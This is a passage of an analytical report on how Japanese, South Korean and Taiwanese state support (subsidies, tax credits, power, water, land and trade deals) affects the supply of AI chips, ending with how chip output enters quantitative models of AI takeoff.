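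Reuters' *Taiwan plans AI projects to boost economy by $510 billion* (2025) gives the official goal for the AI projects as more than NT$15 trillion in economic value by 2040, or about $470 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. Like Japan's ¥160 trillion, this is a hoped-for result, not a budget. The projects will involve buying AI chips but will do little to increase how many TSMC can make. Their funding also depends on the opposition-controlled parliament. According to Focus Taiwan, it passed the 2026 budget after a record delay and cut NT$48 billion ($1.5 billion) from the cabinet's plan.

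### Electricity

TSMC's fabs run around the clock, and a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. Each extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine draws about a megawatt, so newer process nodes need more power per wafer.

TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and the rating agency S&P estimated in 2024 that its share could rise to about 24% by 2030. Taiwan uses a little under 300 terawatt-hours a year. If that total stayed about the same, TSMC would need roughly 45 to 50 terawatt-hours a year more than in 2023, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce. The forecast may be too high, but TSMC has raised its building plans considerably since S&P made it.

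Electricity is no longer cheap for TSMC. The state-owned utility, Taipower, lost heavily when fuel prices rose in 2022, and it passed much of the cost to large industrial users while protecting households. TSMC's rates nearly doubled, with increases of about 15% in 2022, 17% in 2023, 25% in April 2024 and 14% that October. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in October 2024 that the company would soon pay more for electricity in Taiwan than anywhere else it operates.

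A reliable supply of electricity matters more to TSMC than the price. At around NT$4 per kilowatt-hour, 25 terawatt-hours would cost NT$100 billion ($3.1 billion), or 2.6% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. Price increases since 2022 account for almost half of that cost, an amount equal to about three-quarters of what TSMC saved through tax credits in 2025. Higher electricity prices have therefore offset much of the state's tax support for TSMC, although the state also used public money to cover part of Taipower's losses.

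Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor, at Maanshan, in May 2025. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party had long promised to end nuclear power because of the risk of earthquakes and the lack of a permanent site for waste. Business groups and the opposition argue that the island needs nuclear power as a steady, low-carbon source of electricity while chipmakers are expanding. In an August 2025 referendum, about 74% of voters supported restarting Maanshan if regulators found it safe, but the proposal failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of all eligible voters.

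The government has since moved towards a restart. Parliament had already changed the law to let old reactors apply to run for up to 20 more years. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted Taipower's finding that Maanshan could run again, subject to inspections that Taipower expected to take one and a half to two years, so a restart is unlikely to help much before 2028. On S&P's forecast, each of Maanshan's two reactors would cover only about a sixth of TSMC's extra electricity demand by 2030. Taiwan will have to get most of the rest from offshore wind and imported gas, which a blockade could disrupt.

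Since 2024 Taipower has also refused to supply new data centres of more than 5 megawatts in the north, where demand exceeds local supply. This in effect saves scarce power for making AI chips, which other countries can then use.

### Water and land

By spring 2021, Taiwan was in its worst drought in more than half a century. Much of its rain comes from typhoons, and none had made landfall in 2020. The government cut off water to about a fifth of the country's irrigated farmland and compensated the farmers. Homes in Taichung went without water two days a week, while chipmakers in the science parks kept their supply but had to use up to 15% less. TSMC also brought in water by lorry.

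The policy worked for the industry, as TSMC's production suffered little. Farmers' groups objected that the state had put chips ahead of food, and that its payments did not cover suppliers, farm workers or lost customers. Since 2023, large water users have paid an extra charge in the dry season, with discounts for those that recycle water. The government is also building desalination plants in Hsinchu and Tainan, and TSMC increasingly uses treated waste water. These projects reduce the risk of a water shortage, but recycling and desalination use electricity, which is also scarce.

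Land has caused the clearest setback. The state usually assembles the site for a science park, arranges the environmental review, connects the utilities and leases plots to companies. In Longtan, near Hsinchu, it planned a park expansion that required a lot of private land. Residents protested against compulsory purchase, and TSMC, which had considered the site for its most advanced fabs, withdrew in October 2023. TSMC later began construction for its 1.4 nm process in Taichung, partly on a former golf course. In Chiayi, workers found possible archaeological remains in 2024 under the site of a planned packaging plant, so TSMC paused work there and started on the plot next door.

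Neither problem stopped TSMC for long. Sugarcane fields in Taibao, a town in Chiayi, are becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026). TSMC (2026) told shareholders in June that it was preparing several phases of 2 nm fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In July the cabinet said it was securing land for future fabs and supporting their water and power supply, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). As in South Korea, help with land, water and power probably does more for the supply of AI chips than the tax credits, but its monetary value is much harder to estimate.

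### The rule on the newest process nodes

Taiwan wants TSMC to use its most advanced technology at home first. Under a policy known as N-1, the company's foreign fabs must be at least one generation behind its newest process in Taiwan. A stricter version, N-2, would require a gap of two generations.

Officials have been inconsistent about whether to restrict TSMC's production of advanced chips abroad. Early in 2025, the economics minister, J.W. Kuo, said that TSMC should decide for itself whether to make 2 nm chips in the United States, and that companies should base such decisions on profit (The Bamboo Works). In March, another minister, Liu Chin-ching, told parliament that N-1 would apply to TSMC's American investment because Taiwan had to protect its most important technology (TVBS News (2025)). Premier Cho Jung-tai then confirmed the policy (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan's government strengthens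 'silicon shield'*). Later, a deputy science minister, Lin Fa-cheng, described the N-2 version, which Tom's Hardware calculated could keep foreign fabs two to four years behind, depending on what counts as a generation.

The law leaves room for these changes because the amended Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation requires companies to get approval before certain foreign investments but does not mention process nodes. The ministry can refuse an investment that would harm national security or economic development and, in serious cases, can order a company to withdraw from an existing one. Lee (2025) warns in *Corporate Double Exposure* that such broad discretion could turn private companies into instruments of state strategy. Companies also have to satisfy foreign governments, whose rules may conflict with Taiwan's.

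So far the rule has probably changed little. TSMC started making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022 and plans to start in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years later. When the ministry approved 3 nm production in Kumamoto in March 2026, 2 nm chips were already in volume production in Taiwan. TSMC also has its own reason to start each process in Taiwan, because the engineers who developed it can work beside the first production lines there.

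TSMC's additional Arizona fabs will use 2 nm and more advanced processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). TSMC expects to begin 1.4 nm production in Taiwan in 2028, with a 1.6 nm process between the 2 nm and 1.4 nm generations. If officials count 1.6 nm as a full generation, even N-2 would allow 2 nm chips to be made abroad from 2028. If they treat it as a version of 2 nm, TSMC would have to wait for the generation after 1.4 nm. That wait could delay some of the world's supply of the newest AI chips, unless TSMC built the same capacity in Taiwan.

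### The trade agreement with the United States

Taiwan and the United States signed a trade and investment deal on 15 January 2026. The United States agreed to a 15% cap on both its general tariff on Taiwanese goods and its tariffs under Section 232, a law that allows import taxes on national security grounds (MLex's *US, Taiwan sign semiconductor trade deal* (2026)). In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States. Taiwan will also offer $250 billion in credit guarantees, mainly to help suppliers follow those companies.

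The deal rewards chipmakers for building in the United States. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a company building a fab there can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building capacity for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month tariff-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. It would pay a reduced tariff on imports above those limits. A company that wants to keep the larger allowance therefore has a reason to start another fab.

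Companies would invest the first $250 billion themselves, and Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that the agreement set no deadline and left the timing to them (Focus Taiwan). The second $250 billion is in guarantees, which put Taiwanese public money at risk. If Taiwan guaranteed the full amount, borrowers defaulted on 5% of it and lenders lost 60% of the defaulted loans, the guarantees would cost $7.5 billion, almost as much as the ten-year chip programme at home.

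On 16 July TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants. A US Commerce Department statement, published by its standards agency, NIST, presented the increase as a result of the trade deal. In the same statement, TSMC's C.C. Wei said the company was responding to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows how much TSMC would have built in Arizona without the deal.

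Much of the pledged money has not yet left Taiwan. In July the economics ministry approved another $20 billion for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, bringing the total to $44 billion (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026)). That is about a sixth of the pledge, though the subsidiary can also use its own profits and American grants. Taiwan approved $61 billion of outbound investment by all companies in the first seven months of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier (Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (2026)).

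Critics fear that the deal will hollow out Taiwan's chip industry. Cheng rejected this in January, calling the investment an expansion, not a relocation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, pointed out that Taiwan's chip output was on course to nearly double from NT$4.3 trillion ($134 billion) in 2023 to NT$8.4 trillion ($263 billion) in 2026. President Trump, however, has said the United States will have half the world's chipmaking capacity by 2028, which experts consider impossible (Focus Taiwan).

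TSMC's plans support Cheng's view for now. The company has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and intends to build 13 more, for a total of 32, compared with 12 in the United States. The sites vary in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to capacity. Taiwan's share of world output can also fall while its own output rises, and many critics are worried about the share.

The tariff terms of the deal have become less certain. After the US Supreme Court struck down the original tariffs, Washington began replacing them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. In July it imposed a 10% tariff on Taiwanese goods, adding nothing where the ordinary tariff was already 10% or more, according to フォーカス台湾's *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし＝行政院副院長* (2026). In November it proposed further tariffs after investigating whether its trading partners had excess industrial capacity.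 Taiwan's foreign minister said the findings did not set the final rate (應, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*, 2026), and the government expects the agreed 15% to hold, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

The deal matters most to the supply of AI chips if it leads TSMC to build more fabs in total. Building a fab in Arizona instead of Tainan adds nothing to world capacity, and the fab may open later because TSMC has found building in America slower and more expensive. But if Taiwan runs short of power or sites, an Arizona fab could add capacity that the island can't support.

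## How much of this investment would have happened without the state?

Most of the state-supported investment in 3 nm chips and memory would probably have happened anyway, though some of it later or in another country. Rapidus is the main exception. Additionality is the share of a supported investment that the company would not have made without the support. Nobody can observe it directly, because a company decides only once, either with the support or without it. Estimates are therefore based on how profitable the project looks and on what the company builds elsewhere without support.

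### When a grant decides the matter

Suppose a fab costs 100 and the company expects it to earn 130 in today's money, after running costs. The company would gain 30 by building it without a subsidy, so a grant of 35 only raises that gain to 65. If the expected earnings are worth only 90, the company would lose 10 by building, and the same grant turns that loss into a gain of 25. In this case the company builds because of the grant, although a little over 10 would have been enough. Governments rarely know which case they face, because the company makes the forecasts and every applicant has a reason to say it would lose money without a grant.

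Most of TSMC's fabs are worth well over what they cost. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports record earnings on AI demand, and 张 gives a gross margin of 66.4% for that quarter. In a rough calculation, 1,000 wafers a month bring in $240 million a year at $20,000 each, a commonly cited price for 3 nm wafers. If TSMC keeps 70% of that after running costs but before tax, it earns $168 million a year. Ten years of this income are worth about $850 million today, if it starts two years after TSMC spends the money and is discounted at 10% a year. The same capacity costs $470–625 million at the prices reported for TSMC's 2 nm fabs in Tainan. The fab is therefore worth roughly 1.35 to 1.8 times its cost, and TSMC would build it without a grant.

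Kumamoto could be different, depending on how much capacity the reported $17 billion pays for. If it pays for only the 15,000 wafers a month that Taiwan's economics ministry approved, each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity costs $1.13 billion, and the fab is worth $75 for every $100 it costs. A grant for 40% of the cost would reduce TSMC's share to $60 and make the project profitable. If the $17 billion pays for 30,000 wafers a month, the fab is worth about $150 for every $100 it costs and needs no grant. TSMC has not published the figures needed to tell which case is correct.

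Rapidus is the clearest case of a project that needs state support. The companies that bought shares in February 2026 put in only about 3% of the money needed to reach mass production, so private investors evidently do not think the project is worth what it will cost.

Memory fabs are harder to judge because prices change so quickly. Almost any DRAM fab would quickly pay for itself at the average price in the third quarter of 2026, which was about 4.5 times that of a year earlier. But a fab begun now will sell most of its output after 2028, when prices may have fallen far. METI promised Micron its largest grant for Hiroshima in September 2025, before most of the price rise, so the grant may have mattered more when Micron planned the expansion than it would today.

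### New, earlier and moved capacity

How much a subsidy adds to the world's supply of chips depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a subsidised fab makes 10,000 wafers a month. If nobody would have built it without the subsidy, the world gains 120,000 wafers a year for as long as the fab runs. If the subsidy only makes the fab open a year earlier, the world gains a total of 120,000 extra wafers. If the company would otherwise have built the same fab in another country, the world gains nothing, and it loses output if the subsidised site takes longer to open.

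TSMC plans to add 3 nm capacity both with a large grant and without one, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

| | Second fab in Kumamoto | Newest 3 nm fab in Tainan | Converted 5 nm lines in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC announced it | February 2026 (switch to 3 nm) | October 2026 | By April 2026 |
| First 3 nm production | December 2028 | First half of 2028 | Before the new fabs open |
| Main state support | Grant of up to ¥732 billion ($4.6 billion), which may rise | Land, water, power, faster permits, tax credits | Tax credits |
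| 3 nm wafers per month | 6,000 in the first phase | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

TSMC announced the Tainan fab eight months after the switch in Kumamoto but expects Tainan to start production six to eleven months sooner. According to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, C.C. Wei attributed the decision to strong customer demand. Converting 5 nm lines is faster still because the clean rooms and many of the machines are already in place, but each conversion reduces the supply of 5 nm chips, some of which go into AI accelerators. TSMC is also trying to increase output from its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines by planning them together, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

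Kumamoto is also small compared with the expansion TSMC is carrying out anyway. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity will grow from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 210,000 by the middle of 2027. At that pace, TSMC adds the equivalent of Kumamoto's first phase, 6,000 wafers a month, every five or six weeks. If Japan withdrew its money, TSMC would have little trouble fitting that capacity into its plans for Taiwan.

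TSMC probably needs Japan's subsidies to build in Kumamoto on this scale, since it has tied the fab's final size to further support. Most of that capacity would probably have been built elsewhere without the subsidies. Kumamoto would add more to world supply if Taiwan ran out of power, land or workers for new fabs, which is possible by 2030.

Tainan's city government has mostly helped TSMC build sooner. When TSMC's construction team visited the mayor at the end of 2025, the city had already planned an industrial zone and could hand over a site within three months, according to yam News' *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠* (2026). TSMC signed a contract for the land in June 2026 and has begun building a 2 nm fab there, its first on land owned by a local government. SK hynix, by contrast, started its first fab in Yongin three years later than planned. If early planning saves one year on a fab that makes 20,000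 wafers a month, it adds 240,000 wafers, as many as Kumamoto's first phase will make in more than three years.

### What economists have found

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied how chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience. They used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of companies that buy wafers from foundries, covering 2004 to 2019 and about a fifth of the wafers made for such companies. From the prices, quantities and technical details of the orders, they estimated each country's production costs. In their main model, a foundry's experience with a technology is approximately:

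experience = own past output of that technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of that technology

Each doubling of experience cuts costs by about 22%, but this estimate depends heavily on which experience is counted. It is 4.5% if foundries learn only from their own output of the same technology, and 12.4% if they also learn from their other technologies. It rises to about 22% when the model adds learning from other foundries, because foundries that adopt a technology late start with lower prices than the pioneers did. The model treats this as learning from the pioneers, perhaps through shared customers and machine suppliers.

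A company that gets better at making chips as it makes more of them has a good reason to build without a subsidy, and TSMC seems to act on this. The study estimates that typical Taiwanese wafer prices would have been 9% higher if foundries there had ignored the future value of experience. But TSMC earns nothing from what its rivals learn, so foundries may build less than would be best for the world. A subsidy can correct this, although part of the benefit then goes to other countries, which doesn't matter for the global supply of AI chips. The effect across borders is weak for each wafer, since a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from one made abroad. Because TSMC makes far more wafers, Rapidus will still learn much more from TSMC than TSMC will from Rapidus.

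Goldberg and colleagues also found that production costs were 6.8% lower in Japan and 6.6% lower in South Korea than in Taiwan, after allowing for wages, technology and quality. They interpret the gap as a sign of production subsidies, but it could also reflect anything else the model leaves out, such as cheaper electricity. Even if subsidies explain the whole gap, it is small compared with current profits, since at a gross margin of 66%, a 7% cut in costs is worth about 2% of the price of a wafer.

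The study has not yet tested what happens when several countries subsidise chips at once, which would be the most useful result for judging how much investment would have happened anyway. Its price data also end before the AI boom and leave out memory chips. Its historical survey gives some support to Japan's backing of Rapidus, since every country that caught up in chips relied on strong state support at the start and also needed foreign technology, which Rapidus has from IBM. But this evidence comes from countries that succeeded, so it is little help in estimating how often such support fails.

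A 2019 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that nearly all the large chip companies it examined received government support between 2014 and 2018, mostly through research grants and tax relief for research. The OECD measured this support but did not estimate what the companies would have built without it. The amounts are also uncertain. Goldberg and colleagues rank South Korea above China in chip support relative to the size of the economy, but almost all of the South Korean total comes from one $72 billion entry for the Korean New Deal, a recovery programme that reached far beyond chips. Their database contains no new Taiwanese policies for 2010 to 2022, although the OECD counted Taiwan among the main supporters.

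Direct evidence on the South Korean and Taiwanese tax credits is scarce, so the best guide is research on similar policies elsewhere. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) found that a temporary American tax break raised investment in qualifying equipment by about 10% in the early 2000s and 17% in 2008–2010. Small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC are among the largest companies in the world, so their response is probably weaker than the average in that study.

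Studies of local incentives also suggest that most subsidised investment would have happened anyway. Timothy Bartik's *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) reviewed estimates from 30 studies, mostly of American states and cities, and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of 2–25% of the companies that receive them. Japan's grants are much larger relative to the investment than those incentives, so they should change more decisions about location. Official figures on investment in Kyushu cannot test this, because they do not show what companies would have spent there without the grants.

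### Machines, clean rooms and engineers

Money can't quickly increase the supply of everything a fab needs. The hardest item to replace is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. ASML also makes most immersion machines, which project deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water to print a chip's coarser layers. ASML (2026) set out the following plans in July.

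| Year | Standard EUV machines | Immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 65 | About 130 |
| 2027 (planned, up 30%) | About 85 | About 170 |
| 2028 (if up another 30%) | About 110 | About 220 |

By October, ASML expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). High-NA, a newer type of EUV machine, prints finer patterns, but 张 reports that TSMC does not plan to adopt it until 2030.

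If the number of EUV machines made in a given year is fixed, each machine that goes to a subsidised fab is one that another fab does not get. If a machine exposes 75 to 150 wafers an hour on average and each 3 nm wafer needs 20 exposures, one machine can support 2,700 to 5,400 wafers a month. Kumamoto's first phase would then need two or three machines, about 3% of ASML's planned output for 2027. A Rapidus fab producing 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month would need four to 15.

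Rapidus could reduce the world's supply of chips while chipmaking machines are scarce. Suppose one machine supports 4,000 wafers a month, each with 65 large dies. It would help make 156,000 working dies a month in an experienced company's fab with a 60% yield, but only 78,000 in a newcomer's fab with a 30% yield. Until Rapidus improves its yield, the world would get more chips if the machine went to TSMC or Samsung.

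A shortage of machines also weakens tax credits, because suppliers can raise their prices. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10% American tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5–7%, so equipment makers and their workers received between a third and two-thirds of the benefit. ASML seems well placed to raise its prices too. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management stressed on the July call that pricing is flexible and based on the machines' value to customers. ASML's gross margin rose from 54.0% to 57.5% in the following quarter. South Korea's credit alone should raise prices by less than Goolsbee's figures imply, since ASML sells to the whole world, but many countries now subsidise the same machines.

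However, suppliers do respond to demand, with a delay. In July ASML was considering 30% more capacity for 2028, and three months later it was looking for ways to add more. It hopes to achieve much of the growth in its existing clean rooms, and upgrades let fabs process more wafers with the machines they already have. Subsidised orders therefore mostly compete with other orders through 2028, but by 2029 or 2030 they may lead ASML to build more machines. The subsidised fabs in Japan are too small to affect ASML's plans much by themselves, but South Korea's plan to double memory capacity could if ASML expects it to go ahead.

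Clean rooms have a similar delay. Micron's new one in Hiroshima will take about two years to build, even with a subsidy covering a third of the cost.

Experienced engineers may take longest to replace. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way around the world, and each needs people who have already brought a fab into production. In 2023 TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab by about a year because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. A grant that draws a team of engineers to Kumamoto can slow a fab in Tainan in the same way. Spending on training increases the number of engineers, but only after several years. Taiwan's university chip institutes may therefore add more to supply in the 2030s than its much larger tax credits.

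### Would memory makers hold back?

State support in South Korea may add more investment than its cost suggests. A new fab can look profitable on its own and still lose a memory maker money, because the extra supply lowers the price of all the memory the company sells.

Samsung has about 38% of the DRAM market by revenue, so if it made 10% more, total supply would rise by about 3.8%. If each extra 1% of supply lowers the price by 3%, the price would fall by about 11%. Samsung would then sell 10% more memory but earn about 2% less revenue, before paying for the new fab, so it would do better to leave its output unchanged. A government cares about exports, jobs and AI as well as Samsung's profits, so it may want more memory than Samsung does. It can use public promises, quick permits and the threat of losing official goodwill to press the company to build, and none of these appears in a budget.

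Competition, however, gives memory makers a reason to expand. If Samsung holds back, SK hynix, Micron or a Chinese rival can expand and take its customers, and Samsung still faces lower prices. In past booms, memory makers have overbuilt for fear of losing market share. In a boom like that of 2026, they may need little encouragement from the state to invest.

Past slumps suggest that tax credits do little to keep companies investing. When memory prices collapsed in 2022, SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Micron also cut back. South Korea's parliament nearly doubled the tax credit for large companies in March 2023, but SK hynix still made deep cuts. A loss-making company cannot use the credit immediately. Samsung kept its total investment roughly level through the slump, but it had done so in earlier slumps too. It also reduced production from April 2023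 to support prices.

Direct rescues have had more effect. SK hynix, then called Hynix, nearly collapsed in 2001, and banks partly under state control extended its loans and exchanged debt for shares. The United States judged this a subsidy and imposed duties of about 44% on the company's chips in 2003. The company survived and later became the leader in HBM, so the rescue may have done more for AI than any chip programme since. But the rescue may have mattered less than it seems, because Micron had offered to buy the memory business in 2002, and some of the fabs and engineers would have carried on under a new owner.

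A Japanese state-owned bank bought ¥30 billion ($190 million) of shares in the DRAM maker Elpida in 2009, but Elpida went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought the company and still runs its main plant, in Hiroshima, which METI now subsidises. Memory fabs often keep running after the companies that built them fail, so rescuing a company may preserve little capacity that would otherwise have been lost.

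The stock market's reaction to South Korea's June 2026 plan gives some support to the idea that the state is pushing companies to overbuild. *South Korea's chip hub push, led by Samsung, SK, draws KRW896 trillion* (Wang, 2026) reports that the announcement led to a selloff. If investors had expected the companies to build all of this anyway, the news should not have lowered share prices. They may have feared a glut, or that political pressure would lead the companies to choose expensive sites. Either fear implies that the plan changes what the companies will do. But one selloff is weak evidence, since share prices fall for many reasons and the southwestern fabs will not affect memory prices before the 2030s.

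How much the promise to double memory capacity adds also depends on whether the government measures capacity in bits or wafers. If it counts bits, the required growth of 15% a year is close to what memory makers already expected before the plan, because each new generation fits more bits on a wafer. If it counts wafers, the promise is much more ambitious, because the companies would have to add many more clean rooms and machines than they usually do, and they could still slow down if prices fell.

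### A range for each country

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. The first column of figures shows the share of supported investment that the country would lose if the support ended. The second shows the share that would then not happen anywhere, which is what matters for the world's supply of AI chips.

| Supported investment | New to the country | New to the world |
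|---|---|---|
| Japan: TSMC's second Kumamoto fab | 70–95% | 5–25% |
| Japan: Micron's 2025 Hiroshima expansion | 40–80% | 10–30% |
| Japan: Rapidus | 95–100% | 60–95% |
| South Korea: memory fabs | 10–30% | 5–20% |
| Taiwan: advanced logic and packaging | 5–20% | 0–10% |

In Japan, about 35–65% of the combined investment in Kumamoto ($17 billion), Hiroshima ($9.4 billion) and Rapidus ($31 billion) is a net addition that would not have happened without the state. Excluding Rapidus, the share is about 7–27%. It is slightly higher for Hiroshima than for Kumamoto because memory makers have more reason than TSMC to hold back investment. The share for Rapidus is below 100% because the company will take machines and engineers that other fabs could use, and because any customers it wins may order less from TSMC or Samsung, which could then build less.

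South Korea's tax credit, after the rural surcharge, cuts the cost of a fab by about 12% if equipment is three-quarters of that cost. Companies typically invest 0.5–1% more for each 1% fall in cost, so the credit would raise investment by 6–12%. If equipment makers take between a third and two-thirds of the benefit by raising prices, the increase falls to about 2–8%. Faster work on power lines, water and permits could bring the increase to 20%, mainly by making capacity available earlier. Political pressure to expand could raise it further, but the companies have not yet built most of the fabs in the June plan.

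The same calculation for Taiwan's 5% equipment credit gives an increase of about 1–3%. The effect could be zero for TSMC, which already pays close to the minimum tax. The rest of Taiwan's range comes from help with land, water and power. A fab needs all three, but most governments provide them to large industrial customers in some form, so only help beyond that counts as additional. One example is Tainan's early planning, which mostly saves time.

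These figures depend on chip prices staying high enough for companies to want to build. If memory prices collapsed before Samsung and SK hynix finished their fabs in Yongin, the tax credit would add even less investment, while loans or direct payments could determine whether the companies kept building. South Korea's support would then have its largest effect when memory was least scarce.

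## How does chip output enter models of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Quantitative models of takeoff include computing power, so extra chips can change their forecasts, but none of the three main models represents chip factories directly. Tom Davidson's 2023 model limits how fast the world's spending on computing power can grow. Epoch AI's GATE makes computing power more expensive when buyers want a lot of it quickly, and the AI Futures Project's model takes the growth of computing power from a separate forecast. The models also leave open how much chips will matter once AI does the research, because nobody knows how far more or better researchers can make up for a lack of computing power.

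### Spending, price and software

All three models build on the same identity:

effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × software efficiency

Forecasters count compute in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a processor performs. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an Nvidia H100 accelerator cost about $30,000 and could perform around 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year and a billion dollars bought roughly 10²⁷. If programmers found a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the same billion dollars' worth of chips would supply 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute a year. Software improvements like this make every installed chip more useful, unlike improvements in chip design, which benefit only buyers of new chips.

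A limit on chip output enters takeoff models through the price of chips. Suppose the world's factories can make 10 million accelerators a year and buyers offer $300 billion for them, or $30,000 each. If buyers double their offer and the factories cannot make more, each accelerator costs $60,000 and a dollar buys half as much computing power. The DRAM market came close to this extreme in 2026. A modeller can represent the limit as a rising price or as a cap on the growth of physical compute.

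### How fast AI compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 arrived.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6× | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 2.5× | Since 2024 |
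| World stock of AI compute | 3× | 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | About 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | About 5× | Since 2020 |

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an earlier estimate that put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so the newer, lower figure does not by itself mean that growth slowed during 2026. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin ships in volume. Quarterly figures also fluctuate as new products are released. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were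 faster.

The world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By the end of March the total was 20.2 million, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis.

Leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute growth at about fourfold a year. If one company's compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, a company that started with a tenth of the total would own all of it in just under five years. Growth at the leading companies must therefore eventually fall to roughly that of world chip output, however much they are willing to spend.

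In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, under such limits, a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest limit. The supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory would have allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using chips equivalent to 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach nearly 800 million H100-equivalents by March 2030, and one developer could plausibly have 100 million. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, the whole world will have about 100 million by then.

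Chip factories account for only part of the growth in the world's AI computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, background research for a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumed that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, combining about 1.35-fold growth from better chips with 1.65-fold growth from making more of them. Subsidies for chip factories can directly change how many chips are made, but they affect how good the chips are only if they give designers earlier access to a better process node.

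### How three models treat chip supply

Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the first of these models in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI programmed it and put it online with adjustable settings (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The user chooses how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every job, and how much less it takes to train one that can do 20% of jobs. As AI takes over tasks in software and hardware research, software and hardware improve faster, which lets AI take over more tasks. Davidson expected AI to go from 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

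In Davidson's model, spending on the largest training run can grow quickly at first because developers buy chips that would have gone to other customers. Once AI uses a large share of the world's chips, training compute can grow only as fast as total spending on chips and computing power per dollar allow. The model's user sets how fast total spending can grow, based partly on a guess about how quickly companies can build fabs. A user who thinks subsidies speed up construction can raise that growth rate, but the model can't calculate by how much.

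GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, links AI to the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's income between consumption, chips, research and other investment. Adding compute quickly costs more than adding it slowly:

cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1]

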